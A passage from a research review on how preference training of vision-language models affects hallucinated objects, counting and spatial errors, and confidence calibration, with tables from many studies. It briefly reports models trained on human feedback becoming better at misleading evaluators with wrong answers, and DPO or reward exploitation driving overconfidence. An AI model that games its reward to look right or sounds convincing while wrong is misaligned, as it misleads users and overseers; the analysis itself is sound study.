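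If the fall in invented objects was the same on both tests, these two figures allow a rough estimate of the change in all other errors. In the human corrections in *RLHF-V*, objects made up 41% of the errors. With that share, all other errors would have fallen by about 20%. With a share of 60%, they would have risen by about 11%. The published totals are therefore compatible with a modest fall in counting and position errors, no change, or even a rise.

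### Longer descriptions with fewer objects

Some of the reduction in invented objects comes from naming fewer objects. Lee had the untrained and trained 7B models describe 500 COCO photographs.

| | LLaVA 1.5, 7B | After RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Object mentions that are wrong (CHAIR$_i$) | 14.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of the objects in the images that the model names (recall) | 80.5% | 68.4% |
| Kinds of object named per description | 3.2 | 2.2 |
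| Words per description | 90 | 93 |

The length filter seems to have worked, since the trained model writes slightly more than before. However, the model mentions fewer objects, and a comparison at equal length would not reveal this loss.

For the early-stopping comparison, Lee raised the probability that the untrained model ends its text at each step, until its recall matched the trained model's. This lowered the untrained model's rate of wrong mentions from 14.4% to about 7.7%, reproducing 61% of the gain from training (95% interval 48% to 74%). The trained model's rate was still 4.3 points lower at equal recall. On a second set of 500 COCO photographs, early stopping reproduced 58% of the gain, and the remaining difference was 5.0 points.

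On AMBER's images, where RLAIF-V lowered coverage by only 1.8 points, early stopping reproduced just 20% of the gain, with an interval from 6% to 37%.

Another of Lee's tests suggests that the remaining gain reflects better use of the image. Lee took descriptions by the untrained model and measured how probable each object word was under the trained one. Training had made words for real objects about 15 times less probable on average, and words for invented objects about 1,000 times less probable. Most of this difference between real and invented objects disappeared when Lee replaced the photograph with an unrelated one. None of the other preference-trained models that Lee examined showed a comparable effect.

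When Lee made the trained model write longer responses, it recovered only 2% of the lost object recall, and 94% of the additional object mentions repeated a kind of object it had already named. In one case, it had already mentioned the people and the cake, then added a sentence about a lovely moment between the bride and groom with their cake. This fits a scoring rule that penalises wrong claims, gives no credit for correct ones and ignores opinions, although Lee didn't test the cause.

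Lee's study covers only objects, not attribute or relation errors. But a description with fewer objects also has fewer things to count and place. Going from three objects to two, for example, reduces the number of pairs that have a relative position from three to one. Spatial errors per description could therefore fall considerably even if the model still confused left and right at the same rate. Alternatively, the trained model may use the extra words to say more about the objects it names, and so state more numbers and positions than before.

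The same method could settle this. Researchers would record every number and position in the descriptions, stop the original model once it had stated as many as the preference-trained one, and compare the two models' error rates. They would also need to ask questions that require a number or a position, because the trained model may have learned to avoid exact counts by writing "some apples".

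## Whether trained models become more fluent and confident while staying wrong

Suppose a student model counts four apples in the kitchen photograph, which shows three, both before and after preference training. After training, the wrong number may appear in an answer that readers like better, the model may give "four" a higher probability, and it may state higher confidence when asked how sure it is. These changes need not occur together, and researchers have mostly measured them in separate experiments.

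### Better-liked answers with as many hallucinations

The clearest example comes from human feedback. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected answers to about 30,000 prompts from large models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More than 50 annotators scored the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked them overall, which produced over 120,000 preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained three smaller models on these pairs with a variant of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a clear winner.

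| Measure | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | InternVL2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision, win rate | 15.2% → 37.2% | 12.6% → 14.6% | 41.8% → 49.0% |
| MMHal-Bench, average score | 3.22 → 4.08 | 3.33 → 3.42 | 3.02 → 3.10 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 38.5% → 38.5% | 49.0% → 46.3% | 55.2% → 55.4% |
| Object HalBench, answers with an invented object | 44.0% → 41.7% | 42.7% → 42.3% | 38.7% → 37.0% |

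WildVision compares the answers of different models. The 7B model won more than twice as many comparisons after training, but it hallucinated in 37 of its 96 MMHal-Bench answers both before and after. The smaller models' win rates and average scores rose much less.

The average score could rise without a drop in hallucinations because more informative answers also score higher, as with LLaVA-RLHF. Hallucinated answers score at most 2 out of 6, so the 59 answers without hallucinations must have averaged at least 5.4 to bring the overall average to 4.08 after training. Before training, answers without hallucinations averaged at most about 5.2. The hallucinated answers must have averaged at least 1 point after training, so GPT-4o, the grader, rated many of them as informative too.

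With 96 answers, the test could have missed a true change of several points in the hallucination rate. The 37 wrong answers may also not be the same ones, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many concerned counts or positions. Part of the rise in win rate may reflect how the grader scores answers, since Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4o tends to favour the more informative answer even when people prefer the other one.

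The gap likely exists because style is easier to copy than perception. The chosen answers came from much stronger models, and the student's image encoder stayed frozen throughout. Sun and colleagues had found a related problem with LLaVA-RLHF, where plain reward training tended to lengthen answers rather than reduce hallucinations.

AI feedback doesn't always make answers better liked. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) compares several trained models on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general helpfulness. At 7B, LLaVA-RLHF scored 88.9, against 83.0 for LLaVA 1.5, but did worse than the other methods on hallucination. RLAIF-V scored 83.5 at 7B, almost the same as LLaVA 1.5. At 13B, HSA-DPO scored 80.5, against 82.9 for LLaVA 1.5. RLAIF-V and HSA-DPO reward an answer for containing fewer detected errors, so there is little reason to expect their answers to be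 better liked.

In text-only experiments, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that human evaluators were more easily misled by a model's wrong answers after the model had been trained on human feedback. This is a reason to run the same test with images, where a reader who has only the caption cannot check the count.

### How preference training can raise probabilities too far

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% probability are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence and compute

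$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{N_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

where $N_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are their accuracy and average confidence. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

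Researchers first noticed the problem in text models. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) found that alignment training disturbed previously well-calibrated answer probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report as finding that calibration can worsen even as accuracy improves. One explanation is that the reward encourages overconfidence, which *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tries to reduce by correcting the reward model or its scores.

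DPO can also cause overconfidence when every label is right. Suppose the student can't distinguish crowded photographs with three apples from similar ones with four, and 60% of them contain three. A perfect judge then prefers "three" in a share $s = 0.6$ of the pairs. If the student starts out well calibrated, giving "three" a probability of 60%, the optimum derived earlier for DPO becomes

$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

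With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the log-odds by 11, which raises the student's probability for "three" from 60% to 98.9%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability rises to 77%. Either way, "three" is still right for only 60% of the photographs. Ordinary supervised training on the correct answers would leave the probability at 60%, where its loss is lowest. These figures are for the DPO optimum. Real DPO runs stop well short of it, but they move toward it.

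A text-only experiment fits this account. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods. Supervised training gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. For DPO, the chosen answers were the correct labels, and in classification tasks the rejected ones were random wrong labels. The DPO runs used $\beta = 0.05$, at which the multiplier in the formula would be 21. The paper itself attributes the worse calibration to "reward exploitation", and it doesn't test whether a larger $\beta$ would have helped.

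The closest before-and-after figures for vision-language models concern supervised training. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after they learned to follow instructions about images. The table gives results on MMBench, a multiple-choice test.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 54.2% → 74.1% | 44.8% → 75.7% | 0.118 → 0.075 |
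| LLaVA 1.5, 13B | 63.6% → 74.1% | 42.3% → 83.6% | 0.235 → 0.101 |
| Qwen-VL | 74.2% → 76.2% | 60.4% → 75.5% | 0.137 → 0.079 |

Qwen-VL's confidence rose by 15 points and its accuracy by only two, but its calibration improved because it had been underconfident. The 13B LLaVA went from underconfident by 21 points to overconfident by almost 10, and its expected calibration error (ECE) still fell by more than half. A rise in confidence therefore doesn't prove that calibration got worse. A lower ECE also doesn't rule out entrenched errors, because the average can improve while particular wrong answers become more probable. On other datasets, ECE sometimes rose but more often fell.

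### High confidence in wrong counts and positions

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA 1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL on questions that included 1,000 about counting and 1,000 about spatial relations. The models often gave wrong numbers a probability above 90%. For a picture of three baseball players, the answer was "Four", with a probability of 92%. The paper doesn't give a rate for these high-confidence errors or compare models before and after preference training.

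They recommend sampling ten answers and checking whether they match, because when a model is wrong, its answers should vary between, for example, "Four" and "Three". Agreement predicted correctness better than the attention measures they tried, but it could hardly have exposed the baseball error if the model answered with the number alone. Their sampling settings keep only the most probable words needed to reach a combined probability of 90%. "Four" had a probability of 92%, so it would be the only candidate and all ten samples would agree. The method needs some variation earlier in the answer, for example in a written chain of reasoning.

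Confidence also predicts spatial errors poorly, at least in the older models that many preference-training experiments use. *RECAP* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked yes/no questions about relations such as "left of" and "behind", and measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.58 on one benchmark and 0.52 on the other, so the model was about as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.74 and 0.70. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show anything about preference training.

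Some models' confidence is already too high to rise much further. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 general questions about images with an average confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 55.6%. According to the paper, this may partly be an artefact of how it computes confidence for very short answers. Even so, a user who accepted only the model's high-confidence answers would have accepted every answer, including the wrong ones.

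### When a model's own probability is the reward

Some training methods use the student's confidence as part of the reward. The best-known example for images is CSR, from Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*. The student writes several candidates for each sentence of a description, and each candidate $s$ gets the reward

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)R_T(s)$$

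$R_T$ is the probability the student gives to the sentence, calculated as the product of its token probabilities. $R_I$ measures how well the sentence matches the image according to CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. DPO then trains the student with the highest-reward description as the chosen answer and the lowest-reward description as the rejected answer. Zhou and colleagues repeat this process for three rounds.

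With $R_T$ alone, training would reinforce whichever answer the student already finds more probable. If the student gives "four" a probability of 55% and "three" 45%, and the sentences are otherwise equally probable, the sentence with "four" gets the higher reward and DPO makes it more probable still. The image score is meant to prevent this. "Calibrated" in the method's name refers to this correction of the reward, not to a match between confidence and accuracy.

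The correction is strong in principle, because $R_I$ runs from 0 to 100, whereas $R_T$ can't exceed 1 and is small for a long sentence. If the rest of the sentence about the apples has a probability of 0.2, $R_T$ is 0.11 for "four" and 0.09 for "three". At equal weights, any difference above 0.02 points in the image score would determine which sentence is preferred. Whether the model then learns the right number from the pair depends on CLIP. Both scores seem to matter in practice, since the 7B model's average benchmark score rose from 66.6 to 72.4 with both, to 68.5 with $R_T$ alone and to 67.5 with $R_I$ alone.

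Self-rewarding reduced invented objects. Zhou and colleagues trained one model with Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) and another in which the student simply graded its own answers. At 7B, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 48.8% to 24.0% with self-grading and to 21.0% with CSR. The LLaVA-Bench score fell from 63.4 to 61.2 with self-grading but rose to 71.1 with CSR. The self-graded model therefore invented fewer objects but gave lower-rated answers, which is the opposite of becoming more fluent while staying wrong. Neither result covers counting. CSR's 7B model scored slightly lower on the combined counting and spatial questions in CV-Bench, but this may be due to chance.

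Other methods drop the image score and reward the model's certainty directly. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) describes several of them, including one that achieved large accuracy gains from a few training samples. This can work if the model's most probable answer is usually right, but on images where the most probable count is wrong, the reward strengthens the error.

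*VisConf* (2026) includes a counting example of how confidence can favour the wrong answer. Its method weights a model's sampled answers by confidence and by how strongly they draw on the image. InternVL3-8B had to compare the number of grey cars with the number of small metallic minivans. Of its 32 answers, 17 were right, but the weighting selected the wrong answer. A training method that chose answers this way would have marked the wrong comparison as better. The paper presents this single case as a failure of its method.

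### Training models to state their uncertainty

Models can also state how confident they are. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) tried different prompts on four multimodal models. Some prompts made the stated confidence figures more varied, but confidence in wrong answers stayed high.

Training can improve this if the reward depends on being right. A common reward for an answer with stated confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 is

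$$R = a - (c-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one at 20% earns −0.04. If the student is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is lowest at $c = p$, so honest confidence pays best.

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), two of whom had worked on HSA-DPO, extended this idea in *VL-Calibration*. The models they train state one confidence for what they see and another for their reasoning. A further reward ties the visual confidence to how much the model's output depends on the image and how certain the model is of its word choices. The thirteen benchmarks include Super-CLEVR, a counting test, so this study comes closest to measuring confidence in counts before and after training.

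| Super-CLEVR | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.0% → 93.5% | 91.0% → 94.0% |
| ECE | 0.025 → 0.035 | 0.332 → 0.029 |
| AUROC | 0.52 → 0.80 | 0.55 → 0.72 |

Before training, the 4B model had an excellent ECE but an AUROC close to chance. Its stated confidence matched its accuracy on average but was almost useless for identifying wrong counts. After training, both models were noticeably less confident in their wrong counts than in their right ones. The strongest earlier method in the comparison reached an AUROC of only 0.58 at 4B and 0.50 at 8B, so rewarding calibrated answers in general was not enough for counting.

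This training used known correct answers. If an AI judge replaced those answers, the student would learn to predict the judge's approval. Suppose the student's counts are right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 82% of all counts, so the student earns the highest reward by stating 82% confidence, which matches the judge's approval rate but overstates the student's accuracy by 22 percentage points.

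Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, use comparisons instead of a target figure. They reward a model for being more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one to the same question, and for becoming less confident when noise or blur degrades the image. This reduced calibration error compared with rewarding correctness alone, again with known answers. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses preference pairs to encourage a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge without refusing those it can answer. In counting, this could lead a model to say that the apples are hard to count instead of wrongly answering "four".

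There is some doubt about what calibrated models have learned. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the visual description in a model's reasoning with a different one and checked whether its stated confidence changed. Confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases for the original Qwen3-VL-4B, and in 82% to 90% for the version trained with VL-Calibration. Both models were slightly more confident when all of the reasoning was hidden than when three quarters of it was. The trained model may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, without checking what it wrote about the image. These tests used mathematical problems, so results for simple counting could differ.

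### An experiment on confidence in miscounts

No published study appears to measure a vision-language model's confidence in its miscounts before and after training on AI feedback. A first test would require no new training, because the original LLaVA 1.5 and the 7B RLAIF-V model are both available. Researchers would show both models the same images with known counts, ask for a single number, and record the probability of every candidate number.

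Tests of whether training makes models more confident in wrong answers should avoid yes/no questions. Lee found that RLAIF-V training mainly shifted the 7B model's threshold for answering "yes" on POPE. Such a shift makes every "no" more confident and every "yes" less so, even if the model sees the image exactly as before. The tests should also control for difficulty. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a template, with questions about computer-generated scenes in which the number of objects, their spacing and the difference between two counts are known.

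The main result would be how much training changes the log-odds of the original model's wrong number against the right one. Log-odds are better than probabilities here because a rise from 99.9% to 99.99% looks small but multiplies the odds by ten. The comparison also has to follow the same questions before and after training, because training can change which ones the model gets wrong. Suppose a model makes 20 miscounts, ten with 55% confidence and ten with 95%, and training corrects the first ten and leaves the others unchanged. The average confidence of its miscounts rises from 75% to 95%, although the model has not become surer of any wrong answer.

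In a second stage, researchers would look for the cause by training two copies of one student on the same answer pairs, one with labels from an AI judge and the other with human-checked labels. If wrong counts became more probable only with the AI labels, the judge's mistakes would be responsible. If they became more probable with both sets of labels, DPO itself would be the more likely cause, and a larger $\beta$ or supervised training on the chosen answers should reduce the effect. To test whether wrong counts also become more convincing, people could then read the students' answers next to the images, with little time to count, and mark those they believe.

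## Where counting and spatial errors arise inside the model

Even human-checked labels can correct a miscount only if the model being trained has some internal information about the right number. In a model such as LLaVA, an image encoder divides the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projection layer converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the question, layer by layer, and its output layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

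Preference training may change only the later parts of this chain. MM-RLHF, for example, kept the encoder frozen. If the encoder's output is the same for a photograph of three apples and a photograph of four, the language model cannot learn to tell them apart. Training can only teach it which number is more common, or to avoid giving one. But if the encoder's output differs and the student answers "four" both times, correct preference labels could teach it to use the difference.

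### Counting simple shapes

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, tested seven models on images simple enough to rule out most difficulties other than counting. Each image showed one to nine shapes on a black grid. The shapes to count were circles, squares, triangles or stars in one of six colours. Accuracy ranged from 20.5% for CLIP to 74.9% for PaliGemma 2, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The researchers then varied the images.

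| What varied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of shapes | With open questions, accuracy fell steadily as the number rose |
| Type of shape | About 58% for circles and 47% for squares, averaged over models |
| Other shapes in the image | One distractor cost 14 points on average, nine cost 21 |
| Similarity of the distractors | Red circles among magenta circles cost 23 points |
| Layout | PaliGemma 2 did 18 points better on scattered shapes, InternVL3 12 points better on clustered ones |

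To locate the errors, Alghisi and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that each predicted the count from the activations (the numbers that a layer produces) at one point in a model. The encoder's output already contained enough information to predict the count. Probes trained on activations from just before the output layer were almost always right, yet LLaVA-OneVision's own answers were 30 points less accurate. All five models that generate text showed a similar pattern, so Alghisi and colleagues concluded that the output layer was the main source of error.

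They then retrained only that layer, using correct counts. On the simple shapes, accuracy rose by 14 to 21 points, to an average of 78%. On photographs with up to nine objects, after training on similar photographs, it rose by 3 to 8 points, to an average of 62%.

The retrained models still scored well below the probes, which were near-perfect. One reason may be that the output layer was trained on different shapes and colours from those in its test, while the probes were trained and tested on the same ones. The probes' scores may also be inflated, because every layout appeared in 24 versions, one for each combination of shape and colour. Unless the researchers kept all versions of a layout together when they split the data, a probe could have been tested on layouts that were also in its training data.

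The results suggest that correct preference labels could improve counting of simple shapes without any change to the encoder. The evidence is weaker for photographs, where the gain was small. Alghisi and colleagues didn't run the probes on photographs, so the right count may have been missing before the output layer.

### Whether the model knows the count

A successful probe shows that activations contain some information about the count, but the model may not use it, as *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) points out for probes in general. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) tried to address this problem in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*. They studied two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on images with up to nine objects. They trained some probes to predict the true count, others to predict the model's answer, and others to predict whether that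 answer was wrong.

Most probes for the true count had F1 scores above 80%, and those for the largest model were nearly perfect. They performed best in earlier layers than the probes for the model's answer did. The two kinds of probe also relied on largely different directions in the activations. El-Shangiti and colleagues concluded that the models often encode the right count but give a different one as their answer.

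To test causation, researchers pushed the smallest model's activations towards the right number and away from its wrong answer. Accuracy on one set of images rose from about 27% to 46%, while pushes in random directions didn't help. But the researchers used the right number to calculate the direction of the push, so the test shows that the model's answer responds to this direction but doesn't show that the model already had the right count.

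Their correction method doesn't require the right number. When a probe predicts an error, they tell the model that its answer is definitely wrong and ask again. This raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average and by at most 15.6 points, from 34.6% to 50.2% for the 4-billion-parameter InternVL2. Asking that model again about every image worked just as well, with 50.9% accuracy. The probe mattered more for the smallest model, whose accuracy on the same images rose from 26.5% to 31.8% with the probe but fell to 23.5% when it was asked again about every image.

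These gains are weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The smallest model corrected 8% to 17% of the wrong answers that the probes caught, while picking one of the other eight numbers at random would correct 12.5%. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25% to 61%, but if most miscounts are off by one, choosing randomly between the two neighbouring numbers would be right about half the time.

El-Shangiti and colleagues also warn that some encoder probes that predict errors may be detecting how crowded a scene is, because models make more mistakes when there are more objects. Their warning doesn't cover probes for the count, but a similar problem could affect those too. All objects in their synthetic images are the same size, so more objects cover more of the picture.

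Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NumerosityVLM*, tested whether models' answers depend on this covered area. When they shrank the objects to keep the total area constant as their number grew, the four strongest models averaged 79% accuracy, compared with 78% before, so their answers evidently didn't depend on the area. But Fu and colleagues trained their probes on images in which the area grew with the number, so the probes could still have used it.

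The best evidence that a model uses the count comes from Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. They trained a small model to count black stones on a Go board, with a varying number of white stones as distractors. The model learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training images had at most 49 black stones. A probe then checked each patch for a black stone, and the sum of its results matched the true count on boards with up to 120 black stones. The model's own answers were always correct up to 49 black stones and always wrong above that.

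Two further tests suggest that the model had the information and used it. When the researchers masked a few of the stones the probe had found, the model's answer fell by exactly that number. The model could also judge whether a board had as many stones as a text had characters. With 50 to 99 stones, it was more than 70% accurate, although it couldn't name any of these quantities.

Pang and colleagues found a similar problem in Qwen3-VL-32B, though its perception was somewhat noisier. They argue that more data alone won't solve it because models learn separate representations of number for images and text. If so, preference pairs with correct counts might fix errors on the numbers they cover without helping with larger ones.

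Photographs may be different, because an apple in a photograph can spread over several patches or share one with another apple, whereas each Go stone fitted exactly into one patch. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes work that links miscounts to this division into patches. *CountVideoBench* (2026) attributes them more to the encoders, which learn from captions that contain almost no information about number. Given the probing results, the encoders are unlikely to explain failures on simple shapes, but they could still explain failures on crowded photographs.

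### Left and right in the encoder

The encoder looks like a more likely source of error for positions. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared probes on the encoder and the projection layer with the models' answers. The counting images contained one to four objects, and the spatial questions had four possible answers (above, below, left and right), so guessing would give 25% on either task.

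| Task and model | Probe on encoder | Probe on projection | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, LLaVA 1.5 7B | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Counting, LLaVA 1.5 13B | 93.1% | 94.0% | 73.8% |
| Positions, LLaVA 1.5 7B | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| Positions, LLaVA 1.5 13B | 50.5% | 49.0% | 74.0% |
| Positions, LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 49.8% | 49.8% | 37.6% |

The probes were more accurate than the answers on counting, as in the other studies. For positions, LLaVA 1.5 answered more accurately than the probes. Chandhok and colleagues concluded that the encoder loses spatial information and that the language model makes up for some of the loss.

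The language model can't recover image information that the encoder has discarded. Guessing from typical arrangements doesn't explain the 13B model's 74%, because a language model without access to the images scored only 25.6%. The encoder therefore kept much more spatial information than the probe found, probably because the probe received an average over all patches, which blurs where each object is, while the language model receives the patches separately.

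LLaVA 1.5's encoder holds enough information for at least 74% accuracy on these questions, but the 7B model reaches only 63%. The language part therefore has room for improvement, which is encouraging for preference training. Chandhok and colleagues attribute LLaVA 1.5's relative success to its training data. About 35% of its instruction examples concern spatial arrangement, compared with 0.2% of the captions in a large dataset used to train encoders. AVES-DPO's gains on relations also fit this account, although they didn't involve left and right.

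Other studies confirm that the encoder matters. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) removed the signal for horizontal position from the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the model's "left" and "right" answers collapsed. The model therefore needs this signal, but its ordinary mistakes could still arise after the encoder. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) found that the source of errors depends on the question. Errors about the relation between two named objects came mainly from how the model processed the objects' positions, whereas questions with several steps also depended on later layers.

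The weakness may be worse in CLIP, which CSR uses to score sentences against the image. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found that CLIP's representation of a caption only weakly encodes which object is where. CLIP may therefore barely distinguish "a mug to the left of the apples" from "apples to the left of the mug", which would make its scores unreliable for sentences about position.

### Counting by newer models

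In 2025, vision-language models counted less accurately when an image mixed different types of object. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew 1 to 20 triangles, circles or squares on a white background for VLMCountBench, the benchmark in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*. With one type of shape, the best of eight models, Qwen2.5 72B, gave the right number 60% of the time. With all three types in one image, its accuracy fell to 45%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 58% to 30% and GPT-4o from 44% to 23%. Part of the decline may come from crowding, because images with three types contained about three times as many shapes on average.

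Guo and colleagues also asked the models to count each half of the image separately, or one type of shape after another. Neither instruction helped overall. But their comparison may exaggerate the harm, because the baseline matches the results for images with a single type of shape.

Some newer models count simple shapes almost perfectly. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in October 2026, with low reasoning effort where available. The table shows how often four of them gave the exact count.

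| Model | Up to 60 dots | Photographs, 2–10 objects | Photographs, 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 89% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 92% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 74% | 24% |
| Grok 4.5 | 54% | 59% | 14% |

With larger sets of dots, the two Gemini models stayed at or above 80% accuracy up to about 150 dots. They can therefore turn large quantities into the right number, which the small Go model couldn't do. Their errors on crowded photographs must come from something else, probably from trouble finding the objects and keeping track of them. Jia and colleagues let Gemini 3.7 Flash put a numbered tag on each object. Of every 100 objects, it left about 15 untagged and tagged only one twice. Tagging didn't make its counts more accurate.

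Where an error arises affects which remedy is likely to work. Retraining the output layer worked for models that encoded a few shapes correctly but output the wrong number. It would probably help less with a model that fails to detect apples at the back of a crowded table.

Counting also remains difficult in scenes with mixed objects. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) describes a model that can count by drawing a box around each object. It counts correctly in 90% of photographs with 2 to 10 objects, but in only 40% of the photographs in a test with mixed objects.

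The largest gap between models and people appears in scenes with mirrors and glass. In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked roughly seven questions about each set of objects, such as how many cats are visible, how many cats there really are, and how many appear both directly and in a mirror. People answered every question about a set correctly in 96% of cases. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of 40 models, did so in 13%, and GPT-6 Astra in 3%. This measure is strict, since one mistake makes the whole set count as wrong. But the models also made many errors on the simplest question, how many objects are visible. Gemini 3.7 Flash's count was off by 2.7 on average, compared with 0.04 for people.

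These results describe the finished models. They don't show whether training on AI feedback made any of them better or worse at counting.

### Counting and directions across several views

In November 2026, Ran, Mo and colleagues tested a harder kind of counting in *ROAM-Bench*. A model moves through a simulated home or office, chooses where to look, and must recognise when two views show the same object. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the seven models.

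| Task | Number of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count objects | 20 | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| Count rooms that contain an object | 18 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Give a direction relative to other objects | 26 | 62% | 42% | 39% |
| Give the direction back to the start | 30 | 100% | 97% | 97% |

With 20 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so the ranking of the three models on object counts is uncertain. People completed 84% of 100 sampled tasks of all kinds, but Ran and colleagues don't give a separate human score for counting.

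Incomplete exploration explains only some of the errors. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes miscounted even after visiting every required room and getting a clear view of every object. They may have counted an object twice when it appeared from another angle, or counted two similar objects as one.

In the task that asks for the direction back to the start, the model receives its starting and final positions as data and can calculate the answer. In the task that asks for directions relative to other objects, it has to work out the positions from images. The near-perfect scores on the first task suggest that these models can reason about directions and struggle mainly to work out positions from images.

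Ran and colleagues tested this more directly with 139 questions about objects, counts, distances and directions. The seven models together answered 45% correctly after exploring on their own, 65% with a complete set of views, and 78% when they also had depth measurements and camera positions. Similar measurements might help a judge label spatial errors, since depth estimates were part of what improved the small judge in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

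## Preference pairs built to contain wrong counts, positions and readings

If a student model already has usable information about a count or a position, correct labels should help it, and judges that miss errors in either could be holding it back. Several research groups have tested versions of this idea by changing one detail in a correct answer, so they know which answer is wrong without asking a model to look at the image.

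### One changed detail

Wadhawan and colleagues built 30,000 such pairs for VaPR, including about 5,000 on counting and 4,000 on spatial relations. They took questions and reference answers from the supervised training data of LLaVA 1.5 and sorted them by keywords such as "many" and "where". Using only the text, GPT-4o then edited each answer to make it wrong while keeping its style and length.

| Question | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
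|---|---|---|
| How many planes are visible? | Four | Six |
| Where is the man in relation to the baby elephant? | Next to it, in the water | Far away from it, near the edge of the water |

The label is right whenever the reference answer is right. Annotators checked 500 pairs and found that the edit had worked in 97% of them. Their task was to compare the two answers, so this figure is a poor measure of mistakes in the reference answers.

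Because the two answers are nearly identical, the preference label mainly concerns the changed detail. Wadhawan and colleagues also listed the two replacement numbers GPT-4o had used most and barred it from using them until the next update. Otherwise the student model might have learned that a particular number, such as "six", is usually wrong.

The spatial edits are less precise. One moves a toilet from the woods to a tiled bathroom, so a model can reject the edited answer by recognising trees, without comparing the positions of two objects. None of the six published examples in the spatial category depends on telling left from right.

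### Gains of about one point

The table shows accuracy on CV-Bench, the multiple-choice test of counting and spatial skills, before and after DPO on all 30,000 pairs. The last column gives the overall score after supervised training on the same data.

| Model | Counting | Spatial relations | All questions | All questions, supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 54.3% → 57.2% | 71.2% → 70.8% | 62.1% → 62.9% | 59.5% |
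| LLaVA 1.5, 13B | 58.8% → 58.9% | 68.2% → 69.9% | 62.5% → 64.6% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2B | 66.6% → 68.2% | 67.5% → 68.3% | 66.5% → 69.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 67.0% → 66.6% | 79.5% → 81.9% | 75.7% → 76.3% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 68.5% → 68.9% | 74.8% → 75.1% | 71.5% → 72.7% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 68.5% → 69.2% | 90.0% → 90.6% | 80.1% → 81.1% | 69.4% |

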